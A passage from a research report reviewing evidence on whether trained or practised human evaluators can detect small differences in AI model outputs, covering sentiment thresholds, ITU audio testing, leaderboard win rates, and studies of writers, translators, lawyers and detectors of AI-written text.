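In a study closer to language models, *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2016) estimated the smallest difference in sentiment that native speakers can perceive between two words or short phrases. For each set of four terms, ten people picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score, from −1 to 1, was the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative.

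Kiritchenko and Mohammad then took pairs of terms whose scores differed by a given amount and calculated how often people's choices had put the higher-scoring term first. Agreement passed 90% at a difference of 0.4. They defined the least perceptible difference as the score difference from which they could be 99.9% confident that agreement was above 50%. This threshold was 0.069 for general English, 0.080 for terms from English tweets and 0.087 for terms from Arabic tweets.

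This is a much weaker standard than 75% correct. If agreement follows a normal curve that reaches 90% at a difference of 0.4, it is only about 59% at 0.069 and doesn't reach 75% until about 0.21. The 0.069 figure describes a large pool of judgements, and collecting more would lower it without anyone's perception getting sharper. The scores and the agreement also come from the same answers, which probably makes agreement look slightly higher than it would in a fresh sample.

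The figure still works as a rough lower limit. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2016), Kiritchenko and Mohammad used it to decide which modifiers noticeably change a word's sentiment. Negators such as "never" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average. Adverbs such as "very" and "fairly" moved them by 0.201 on average, and at least a quarter of the phrases with these adverbs differed from the original word by less than 0.069.

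The 0.069 figure does not establish that readers would notice the effect of Dima and colleagues' gloomy system prompt, which lowered the average sentiment of book reviews by 0.16. Software scored those reviews on a different scale, and the reviews differed from one another by much more than 0.16.

### How audio engineers select expert listeners

Audio engineers have had a standard procedure for detecting very small changes in sound since 1994. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published the current version, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (BS.1116), in 2015. The procedure is for sound so close to the original that people miss the difference without careful controls. It uses only expert listeners, and the ITU does not intend the results to describe the general public.

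On each trial the listener can switch freely between three versions of a short recording. Switching is nearly instant because people's memory for sound is unreliable over longer periods. Version A is the original. One of B and C is the processed version, and the other is a hidden copy of the original. The listener grades both against A, from 5.0 (imperceptible difference) down to 1.0 (very annoying), and may give 5.0 to only one of them. The ITU suggests this last rule because some cautious listeners could apparently hear tiny flaws but gave two 5.0s rather than commit themselves.

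Organisers can screen listeners beforehand using hearing tests or their results in earlier experiments. The listeners then train in small groups for up to three hours on the recordings they will grade later, and may discuss the flaws they hear. According to the ITU, good training can turn some people with low initial ability into experts for the purposes of the test.

After the test, the analysts check whether each listener was guessing. They subtract the grade for the hidden original from the grade for the processed version. These differences average about zero for someone who guesses and fall below zero for someone who hears the flaws. The analysts use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average is significantly below zero. For example, a listener whose differences average −0.3 over 15 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.6, has a t of −1.94, which is beyond the 5% cut-off of −1.76,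 so the analysts keep the listener's data. They leave very easy items out of this check, because otherwise someone who hears only obvious flaws might pass. They must never exclude a listener for disagreeing with the panel's average.

A panel's failure to hear any difference is evidence that there is none only if the test was sensitive enough. The ITU therefore recommends adding "anchors", flaws that earlier research has shown to be audible to experts but not to other people. If the listeners miss those too, the organisers have to replace the listeners who failed and repeat the experiment. Testers should run a similar check on a panel that sees no difference between two versions of a language model, using a subtle change they know specialists can detect.

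BS.1116 discards the data of any expert who fails, so it does not show that experts hear more than other people. About one in twenty people who guess would also pass a test at the 5% significance level. The standard's approach to expertise is still useful because it relies on performance in the experiment itself. The ITU notes that the same listener may be expert enough for one experiment and not for another. Likewise, an editor with years of experience might not detect a particular change in a model's prose.

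### What a 55% win rate means

Public votes between two models are much easier to collect than threshold measurements. Leaderboards often convert the share of votes that a model wins, p, into a difference on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀[p ÷ (1 − p)]

A 55% win rate corresponds to a difference of about 35 Elo points. If each vote were a correct or incorrect answer in a two-way forced choice, that win rate would correspond to a d′ of √2 × z(0.55), or 0.18. A tester would need about 780 independent votes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split.

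| Win rate | Elo difference | d′, if votes measured discrimination | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 0.07 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 0.18 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 0.36 | 190 |
| 75% | 191 | 0.95 | 29 |

Repeated votes by one person, or many votes on one prompt, are not independent, so real leaderboards may need more.

The d′ column can be badly wrong, because voters say which answer they prefer, not which version they think wrote it. Suppose an update makes a model present most of its answers as tables, which half the voters like and half dislike. The win rate is 50%, which converts to an Elo difference and a d′ of zero, although every voter can immediately tell the versions apart.

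Suppose voters can tell which version is which with probability a, and a share b of them prefer the new version. The new version's win rate is then ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A win rate of 55% could mean that everyone prefers the new version but can pick it out only 55% of the time, or that everyone can pick it out and 55% prefer it.

Repeat votes can separate these two cases. If the same people vote again on fresh answers from the same two versions, those who can barely tell the versions apart will choose the same version both times in only 50.5% of cases, while those who can tell them apart perfectly and have firm tastes will always do so. The test misses people who see the difference but don't care, since their votes look like guesses. To measure their sensitivity, the tester has to show them labelled examples of both versions and then ask which version wrote each new answer.

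## Do evaluators with specialised training see differences that others miss?

Specialists and lay people often disagree about AI outputs, but this disagreement alone doesn't show that specialists see more. They may notice the same things and value them differently, or they may be harder to please. The studies below compare preferences, quality ratings and attempts to pick out human text. None had participants judge whether a model had changed, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether specialists are better at detecting such changes.

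### Trained writers and general readers

In the largest comparison, which concerns literary prose, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Almost all had, or were working towards, a Master of Fine Arts, the highest American degree for practising writers. For each of 50 well-known authors, three of the writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of the content required. Three AI models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

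The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with an AI passage imitating the same author and hid which was which. The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Three writers and 19 general readers judged each pair. For quality, they picked the better-written passage. For style, they also saw a passage by the real author and picked the closer imitation.

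In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors in turn. This produced 90 more pairs and brought the total to 10,920 judgements.

| Judgement | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted models | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
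| Quality, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the AI passages came from prompted models, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. The general readers had no clear preference on style and favoured the AI passages on quality. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups favoured the AI passages on style and quality.

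The odds ratios make readers' choices look more lopsided than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but each ratio seems to be the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage about 27% of the time, those odds are roughly 0.36 and 2.8, and their ratio is 0.13. Readers therefore chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one. The percentages in the table come from the same calculation, and those for the fine-tuned model match the researchers' published win probabilities.

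The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. Fleiss' kappa measures this agreement, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers, which means two trained readers would choose the same passage about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%. On style, the kappas were 0.58 and 0.10. After fine-tuning, they were 0.67 for trained readers and 0.12 for general readers on quality, and 0.54 and 0.26 on style.

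Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used a smaller lay panel of 131 people and decided each pair by majority vote. With prompted models, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs for quality and 72.0% for style, while the lay judges preferred it in 44.0% and 52.7%. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI passage for quality in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%, and both groups preferred it for style in about 80%.

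This is not an independent replication, because the 28 writers are the same and the matching agreement figures suggest that their judgements are too. Majority voting also widens a lead. If three readers each independently choose the human passage 73% of the time, their majority will choose it about 82% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the AI passages won only 56% of 150 pairs on quality among lay judges, which could easily be due to chance, and 47% on style, although Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe these judges as consistently preferring AI writing.

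### Sharper perception or different taste?

Chakrabarty and colleagues treat the general readers' choices as a distinct preference, not as noise. On quality, these readers favoured the AI prose in 57% of 2,850 judgements, well above what guessing would produce. But that figure, like the 55% win rate discussed earlier, could come from many readers with divided tastes, or from a few who saw a difference and all liked the AI prose while the rest guessed. The low agreement between readers doesn't show which explanation is right, because two readers would agree on about 51% of pairs in either case. Each reader judged several pairs, so the published data may show whether individual readers chose consistently.

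The style judgements give a better reason to think that trained readers perceived more. General readers split evenly over the prompted passages but chose the fine-tuned model's passages 80% of the time, so they could recognise a closer imitation when the gap was wide enough. Trained readers already leaned strongly one way with the prompted passages, as expected if they could detect smaller differences. However, nobody knows which imitation was closer to the original. The trained readers had also collectively written the human passages, and may have favoured work by people trained in similar programmes.

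The trained and general readers must have differed partly in taste. After fine-tuning, the general readers favoured the AI passages by a wider margin than the trained readers did. If the trained readers had differed only in noticing more, their margin should have been at least as wide.

A further analysis adds little evidence that trained readers perceive finer differences. The researchers scored the passages with Pangram, a program that detects AI text. A high score cut the odds that a trained reader would choose a prompted passage for style by a factor of 6.3, and made almost no difference to general readers. But Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score was nearly equivalent to the label "AI". The factor of 6.3 is the inverse of the odds ratio of 0.16. Three measured features of the prose, including the density of clichés, together accounted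 for about a quarter of the effect. It is unclear what else put the trained readers off.

The judges' written reasons suggest that training affected how people judged a feature as well as whether they noticed it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and more often quoted specific lines. In one pair, two experts cited the same image as a reason for their choice. One lay judge complained that the sentences were "unbearably long" in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. That judge noticed the feature but did not know that it counted in the passage's favour. Such a reader would probably notice if a model's sentences became longer after an update.

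Pay may also have contributed to the gap. The trained readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons or $100 for ten style comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Higher pay gave the trained readers more reason to take care, and the experiment can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of training.

The writers also sometimes misjudged their own ability. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them and revealed that AI had written some of the passages the writers had preferred. One writer had expected to be better at recognising AI writing, and another worried about having chosen passages mainly for readability. These reactions need some caution, because nobody had asked the writers to identify AI text during the experiment, and what they read before the interview might have lowered anyone's confidence. Each had received 15 pairs in which a judge had preferred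 the AI passage, including ten in which the other passage was the writer's own.

### What the verdicts reveal about a changed model

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, so the two rounds of the experiment can serve as a rough before-and-after comparison. On quality, trained readers chose the AI passage 27% of the time in the first round and 58% in the second, while general readers went from 57% to 70%. By the formula used earlier for refusal rates, a tester who knew only how often the AI passage won would need about 35 verdicts from trained readers on each version to detect the change, or about 230 from general readers. On style, the corresponding numbers are about 15 and 37.

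By this measure, the trained readers' verdicts carried more information about the change, especially on quality. The comparison is rough because the first round included two other companies' models and 20 more authors, and the calculation assumes that every verdict is independent. No reader compared the prompted and fine-tuned versions directly. Training a model on an author's complete works is also a much larger change than the ones most users complain about.

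### Professional translators and crowd workers

Unlike a short story, a translation has a source text that a professional translator can check it against for errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared professional translators' ratings with those of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The translations were of news articles from WMT 2020, a machine-translation competition. Each English article had three human and seven machine translations into German, and each Chinese article had two human and eight machine translations into English.

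The crowd and the professionals both rated each sentence from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect) and could see the surrounding text. The crowd gave one rating per sentence and the professionals gave three. A separate panel of professionals marked individual errors and how serious they were. All the raters were native speakers of the target language, and the professionals did not know which system had produced each translation.

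| Translation into German | Crowd workers' average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-rated machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-rated machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals gave lower marks than the crowd, and they also distinguished between translations that the crowd thought nearly equal. They rated the best human translation only 0.15 below the crowd's average, but the worst machine translation 1.53 below. A uniformly stricter standard would have lowered every score by a similar amount.

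Some of the disagreement arose over the human paraphrase, for which linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. The crowd workers rated it below two of the seven machine translations, while the professionals rated it above all of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate, whereas professionals could recognise that the freer wording was correct.

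The professionals' advantage is less consistent when comparing one machine translation with another, which is closer to comparing two versions of a model. The professionals and the crowd ranked the seven German machine translations in almost the same order, with only one adjacent pair swapped. The professionals' averages were more spread out, but the crowd's ratings would have been enough for someone who only wanted to know which system was better.

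The crowd did much worse with Chinese. The two professional panels agreed on the order of all eight machine translations, apart from one tie, even though the top six were within 0.06 points of one another on the seven-point scale. The crowd agreed with the professionals about the two worst systems, but its order for the other six was largely unrelated to theirs. It also rated one machine translation above both human ones. The Chinese results are probably the best evidence here that specialists can detect subtler differences between automatic systems, but the professionals supplied three times as many ratings, which would have made their averages steadier.

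A single professional's opinion of a single sentence is still not necessarily reliable. The professional panels agreed closely on whole systems but only moderately on individual sentences (a rank correlation of about 0.5). Freitag and colleagues estimated that, even with professionals marking every error, it would take 951 sentence ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese to come close to the full study's ranking. A translator who reads a few dozen sentences after an update has far less evidence.

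Professional credentials didn't guarantee a good result either. The competition's own raters for German, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked a machine translation second and the human paraphrase last of the ten. But they rated only some of the documents for each system and gave fewer than one usable rating for every two sentences, so the result may be due more to sparse data than to the raters' ability.

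*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim that machine translation from Chinese had matched human quality. The original claim relied on bilingual crowd workers, and the follow-up compared professional translators with bilingual people who had no translation qualifications as evaluators. According to Freitag and colleagues, this and related work showed that professionals could tell human from machine translations when crowd workers could not. *Attaining the Unattainable?* also describes an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little. The crowd workers may have given higher marks only because they were more lenient. Leaving errors uncorrected looks more like missing them, although a worker in a hurry might notice an error and leave it.

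By 2022, the competition was testing automatic measures of quality against professionals' error markings. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 15 translators supplied these markings for three language pairs. Using the markings this way shows that researchers had come to trust professionals, but it doesn't provide another comparison with lay people. The detailed results above concern systems from 2020, and lay readers may find newer systems' mistakes even harder to spot.

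### Human judgements of compressed models

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) appears to show that people notice damage from quantization that automatic tests miss. The researchers compressed several models, including the 103-billion-parameter version of Cohere's Command. Native-level speakers of five languages then saw two unlabelled answers in random order, one from the 16-bit original and one from a compressed version, rated each and said which they preferred. For a 4-bit version answering 150 difficult prompts in Japanese, the researchers report a 16.0% drop according to these evaluators and a 1.7% drop on automatic tests.

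The 1.7% is an average fall in benchmark scores, whereas the 16.0% is how far the compressed model's win rate was below 50%, expressed as a share of 50. The compressed model therefore won 42% of the time. With 150 prompts, chance would produce a result at least that far from an even split about one time in twenty.

The same evaluators preferred an 8-bit version to the original on easier Japanese prompts, by about 56% to 44%, although the two versions' benchmark scores were almost the same. Differences of this size may therefore be partly due to chance. When the four languages other than English are pooled, the 4-bit version has a win rate of about 45% on the difficult prompts. That result is harder to attribute to chance, but the loss is less dramatic than a reader might infer from "16.0%".

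The human evaluators didn't detect much more than automatic judges did on the same task. When Marchisio and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between the same pairs of answers, the 4-bit version's win rate was about 42% in Japanese and 44% across the four languages, though a second automatic judge, a model built to predict human preferences, found no difference in Japanese. The large gap between 16.0% and 1.7% therefore probably comes more from comparing whole answers to hard prompts, instead of benchmark scores, than from any special human ability. The study also doesn't test the effect of expertise, because it had no less qualified evaluators to compare with the native speakers.

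In a later study, human judges recorded a smaller change than software did. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examined how compression affected eight small models' responses to harmful requests. A program that searched for the usual phrases of refusal counted fewer refusals from the 4-bit versions. Two people who labelled the answers also found more harmful compliance, but the increase was only about half to two-thirds as large as the program's drop in refusals. The human judgement was better in this case because an answer can lack the usual phrases of refusal and still give no help, which a careful reader can recognise.

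Some human evaluations of compressed models don't test whether people notice the compression. In *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025), raters judged 82% of the code from compressed models to be acceptable or good. That helps someone decide whether to use such a model, but a score for the compressed version alone doesn't show whether a programmer would notice a switch from the original. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate loss of performance in other languages on a benchmark, but a benchmark may not show whether the writing sounds natural. Native speakers would be clearly better at judging that.

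An evaluator trained for this exact task can still miss small differences. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) describes a 16-bit model trained to recognise text from its own 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Given a single text, the model could not tell which version had written it. Given two texts, it identified the 4-bit copy's text more often than chance, but it still could not tell 8-bit from 16-bit. This result doesn't measure human ability, but the model was trained on labelled examples of the difference it was tested on, and few human specialists have had such training.

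### Lawyers and simulated witnesses

Legal experience gave two of three lawyers no visible advantage in picking out real testimony. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that simulates a witness so that lawyers can practise their questioning before a trial. They showed the three lawyers the background to a case, the preceding exchange, the next four questions and two sets of answers, one from a real witness and one from the simulator. Without knowing which was which, the lawyers chose the set that was more plausible as real testimony, or answered "tie" or "neither".

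| Lawyer | Chose the real testimony | Chose the simulation | Tie | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Senior litigator | 14 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| Senior arbitration counsel | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The associate and the litigator chose the simulation slightly more often than the real testimony. Their results are consistent with guessing, although they made so few firm choices that they might still have had a slight ability to tell the two apart. The arbitration counsel chose the real testimony 45 times out of 50 and never chose the simulation.

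The counsel's experience is the most likely explanation for the gap. Vetticaden and colleagues point out that the counsel had an engineering background, had helped to develop legal simulations and was much more familiar with this system and with AI-generated text. Seniority doesn't explain the gap, since the litigator was senior too. However, only one evaluator had this experience. The litigator also judged an adjusted version of the test, so the three scores are not strictly comparable.

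The wording of the question, "Which is more plausible?", may also have mattered. A lawyer who has met many strange witnesses could find both sets of answers plausible and still suspect that one came from a machine. Some of the associate's 20 ties might reflect such suspicions, which a forced choice between real and simulated testimony would have revealed.

### Where subject knowledge helps

The two lawyers knew what testimony sounds like, but the simulator produced plausible testimony, so their training gave them no particular mistake to catch. The professional translators did have mistakes to catch, and in the German translations their error scores for the machine systems averaged about three times those for the two ordinary human translations. The most common serious error was mistranslation, and a reader has to understand the source text to recognise most mistranslations.

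Subject training is therefore most likely to help when an update introduces subject errors that lay readers can't check. A translator should detect a smaller rise in mistranslations than other users could, provided that the translator reads enough of the output and compares it with the source. As with the pharmacologist mentioned earlier, that advantage probably doesn't extend to changes in tone. Writers are trained in style, and they did respond more strongly than general readers when the model's prose changed. The experiment doesn't show how much of that response came from noticing subtler differences rather than having stronger preferences.

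## Does long practice with AI models sharpen detection?

The best evidence that long practice sharpens detection comes from experiments in which people tried to tell AI text from human text. Those differ much more than the outputs of two versions of a model, so people who do well in these experiments may still not notice an update.

### Three hundred articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read short non-fiction articles. Half came from eight American publications, and AI models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision. They did not see the titles and were not told which answers were right.

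Five practised evaluators, who used AI models daily or weekly and worked with them on writing, judged all 300 articles in five batches of 60. Four other people, who did not use AI for writing or had barely tried it, judged only the first batch, in which the AI articles came from GPT-4o. In the table, a hit is an AI article labelled as AI, and a false alarm is a human article labelled as AI.

| First batch | Practised evaluators | Others |
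|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| False alarm rate | 4.0% | 51.7% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| Criterion, c | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

(The text of the paper gives false alarm rates of 3.3% and 52.5%, which would change d′ only to about 3.3 and 0.11.)

Both criteria are close to zero, so neither group leaned far towards either answer. The practised evaluators could tell the two kinds of article apart and were not simply readier to say "AI". The others could hardly tell them apart but were nearly as confident, so confidence is a poor guide to whether to believe someone.

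### What the practised evaluators looked for

Both groups looked at vocabulary, grammar and tone, but the less practised readers often drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, whereas the practised evaluators knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The less practised readers expected people to write more correctly than AI, but the human articles contained more grammatical slips. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, which led to many false alarms.

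The practised evaluators mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They noticed, for example, lists of exactly three items and "not only but also" sentences. Other clues took more reading to find, such as quotations from different people that all sounded alike.

The five differed in the clues they relied on. Only one noticed the names the models gave invented people, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet included an Emily or a Sarah. Another concentrated on how an article flowed and whether its details were specific, and a third on whether the quotations sounded natural.

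### How Russell and colleagues chose the five

These results show that some practised people recognise AI text very well, but they don't show that practice usually makes people good at it. In a pilot with five readers, one, a freelance editor who used AI models every day, scored almost perfectly. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who often used AI models, had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. Each began with five articles that most of the pilot readers had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first batch, and four of those five reached the required 54 correct answers out of 60. These four and the editor became the practised group.

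The first batch therefore served both to select the group and to measure it. Members had to score at least 90% on it, and a score of 90% with equal numbers of misses and false alarms gives a d′ of 2.6. But the ability of these five people was clearly real, because they did about as well on fresh articles. Their average rates correspond to a d′ of 2.8 on the second batch and 3.4 on the third, neither of which was used for selection.

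The source of that ability is less clear. Six of the ten recruits did not qualify, despite having similar experience. Frequent use doesn't seem to be enough, since one of the four unsuccessful pilot readers used AI models every day, for work in finance and operations, while three of the successful five used them only weekly. Working with words doesn't seem to be enough either, since the other three unsuccessful readers included a writer and an English tutor. Perhaps readers need both an editor's attention to wording and a lot of exposure to AI text. In this report's terms, the five were both expert and practised evaluators, so the experiment can't separate the effects of expertise and practice.

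### When the cues stopped working

The later batches tested whether the skill carried over to other models. The second used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third used GPT-4o with each sentence paraphrased. The fourth used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the experiments. For the fifth, Russell and colleagues paid the five evaluators to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guide and told o1-pro to write articles that a reader following the guide would not detect. They call this "humanising" the text.

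| Hit rate (false alarm rate) | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| Evaluator 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| Evaluator 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| Evaluator 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
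| Evaluator 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
| Average of the five | 93% (3%) | 94% (10%) | 95% (4%) | 79% (3%) | 74% (7%) |
| Majority vote | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Evaluator 3 caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased articles, then only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro and none of the 30 humanised ones. The new model used contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually", and Evaluator 3 took this informality as a sign of a human writer. That rule may have worked on earlier models, which wrote more stiffly, but it failed once a model wrote informally. Without feedback, Evaluator 3 could not discover the mistake.

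Evaluator 2 had a milder problem with Claude's articles, where sensitivity fell to about 1.4. This evaluator had never used Claude and relied more than the others on a list of overused words, which were mostly ChatGPT's. But three others who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles, and Evaluators 4 and 5 did no worse on o1-pro, even after the humanising. So a change of model does not generally wipe out the skill. How much of it a person keeps seems to depend on whether the new model shares the habits that the person had learned to recognise.

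Russell and colleagues emphasise the majority vote, which was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Evaluator 3's collapse doesn't show in that result because only three of the five evaluators need to be right. If Evaluator 3 had missed every humanised article and the other four had made their mistakes independently, the vote would still have caught about 97% of them. This is a good reason to hire a panel, but it doesn't help someone working alone, who might perform like Evaluator 4 or Evaluator 3 and has no easy way to tell which.

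Evaluator 3's explanations did reflect a difference in the o1-pro batch. Two-thirds of them mentioned formality, whereas none did in the Claude or paraphrased batches. The other evaluators also began to write more about features that made a text sound human, and the group's average confidence fell from 4.48 to 4.21. If asked whether a new model had written the o1-pro batch, Evaluator 3 might well have said yes.

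### AI researchers in nine languages

In a larger study, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 native speakers who know AI models well on nearly 8,800 examples in nine languages. In most tests, the evaluator saw a human text and an AI text side by side and had to pick the human one. Average accuracy was 87.6%, but it ranged from about 50% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and Arabic tweets to 100% on some sets of news.

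All 19 were AI researchers or practitioners, so the study can't show how much their experience helped. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2023) that did include less experienced people, using answers from GPT-3.5. Eight frequent users of AI models averaged over 90%, while nine people with little or no experience scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. That agrees with the gap in Russell's first batch, though these groups were also small and GPT-3.5 is now very old.

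Some of the clues in the multilingual study had little to do with prose style. The AI texts often contained formatting symbols or stray English words, while the human texts tended to be solid blocks of plain text, possibly because of how the datasets were compiled. The evaluators then wrote new prompts telling the same models to avoid the giveaways they had noticed. When they repeated the test on 13 of the 16 datasets, average accuracy fell to 72.5%. If every test had been a two-way forced choice, d′ would have fallen from about 1.6 to 0.8, meaning the new prompts removed about half of the evaluators' sensitivity.

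### Practice with feedback

People can learn to recognise AI text quite quickly if they get feedback on their mistakes. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o continue several hundred Czech texts of many genres. They then showed 254 native speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from the AI continuation and one from the original. They randomly assigned each person to see either the right answer after every pair or only a total score at the end.

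Participants who got feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time (d′ of about 0.55), compared with 55.4% (d′ of about 0.19) for those who didn't. The feedback group improved over time, with a fitted trend rising from roughly 55% correct on the first pair to 74% on the last, while the other group showed no reliable change.

Feedback mainly seems to have corrected false beliefs. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that a human had written the more readable passage. People without feedback held on to this assumption more firmly. They also scored lowest, below 50%, when they were most confident. In the feedback group, the most confident answers were usually right.

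Milička and colleagues found that how often people used AI made no significant difference in either group. This is consistent with the finance worker in Russell's pilot, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from practice. Among participants without feedback, the margin of error is wide enough that daily users could have twice the odds of answering correctly compared with people who never use AI. The study also did not separate people who edit AI prose from those who ask a chatbot for recipes.

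Russell's evaluators got no feedback during the experiment, but their work had probably given them similar feedback beforehand. An editor who asks a model for a draft knows a model wrote it, and has to fix what sounds wrong line by line. Ordinary users also know they are reading AI text, but they mostly read it for the content. In an earlier experiment that Milička and colleagues discuss, labelled examples of human and AI text improved people's performance significantly, while written advice about what to look for did not.

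### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Russell's experiment with the models of 2026. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that 1,054 participants could not distinguish AI news from human news, but the newest model they tested was GPT-4o, which Russell's practised evaluators had found easy to detect. About 98% of the texts came from AI, so only around 50 of the 2,318 judgements were of human articles. The paper also states that every participant judged at least five articles, which would require more than 5,000 judgements, not 2,318. Participants who called themselves familiar with fake news judged more accurately, but familiarity with fake news is not the same as practice with AI models.

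Software can still distinguish recent AI prose from human prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Like the statistical tests described earlier, this experiment measures what the text contains. It doesn't show whether a practised person could learn to see the same clues, or whether an editor who learned on GPT-4o can still see them.

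### Telling one model from another

The clues that give away AI text are often useless for telling models apart, because the models share them. A reader might suspect AI after seeing the names Emily and Sarah repeatedly in just a few articles. But 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included one of those names. By the formula used earlier for refusal rates, a reader relying on that clue alone would need about 770 articles from each model to tell the two apart.

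Only one experiment here asked people to name the source of a text, and they did badly. Wang and colleagues report that in this earlier study, annotators with doctoral-level training in language processing picked the right source out of four 21.2% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They saw only one text for each judgement and, as far as the summary shows, had no particular familiarity with each model. A daily user might do better with a model they know well.

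AI models' texts may contain differences that evaluators could learn to recognise. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It managed at most 35% for the other eight developers, and it usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. So how much two models' texts differ depends heavily on which models are compared, and successive versions from one company may be even more alike.

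### Can a daily user learn to spot updates?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. The environment must offer stable cues, meaning signs regularly connected with what the person is judging. The person must also have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

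Daily users have fairly good conditions for learning how a model normally behaves. The model's habits are stable between updates, users see them many times a day, and they often find out quickly when an answer is wrong or a piece of code fails. This practice could well help them recognise when an answer is unusual for the model.

Even regular users get few chances to learn to judge whether a model has been updated. Someone who put ten questions a day to "deepseek-chat" during the nineteen months mentioned earlier would have read nearly 6,000 answers but seen only about ten releases. Those releases may also have little in common. One update may make answers shorter and the next make them longer, so a sign that revealed the last change may not help detect the next.

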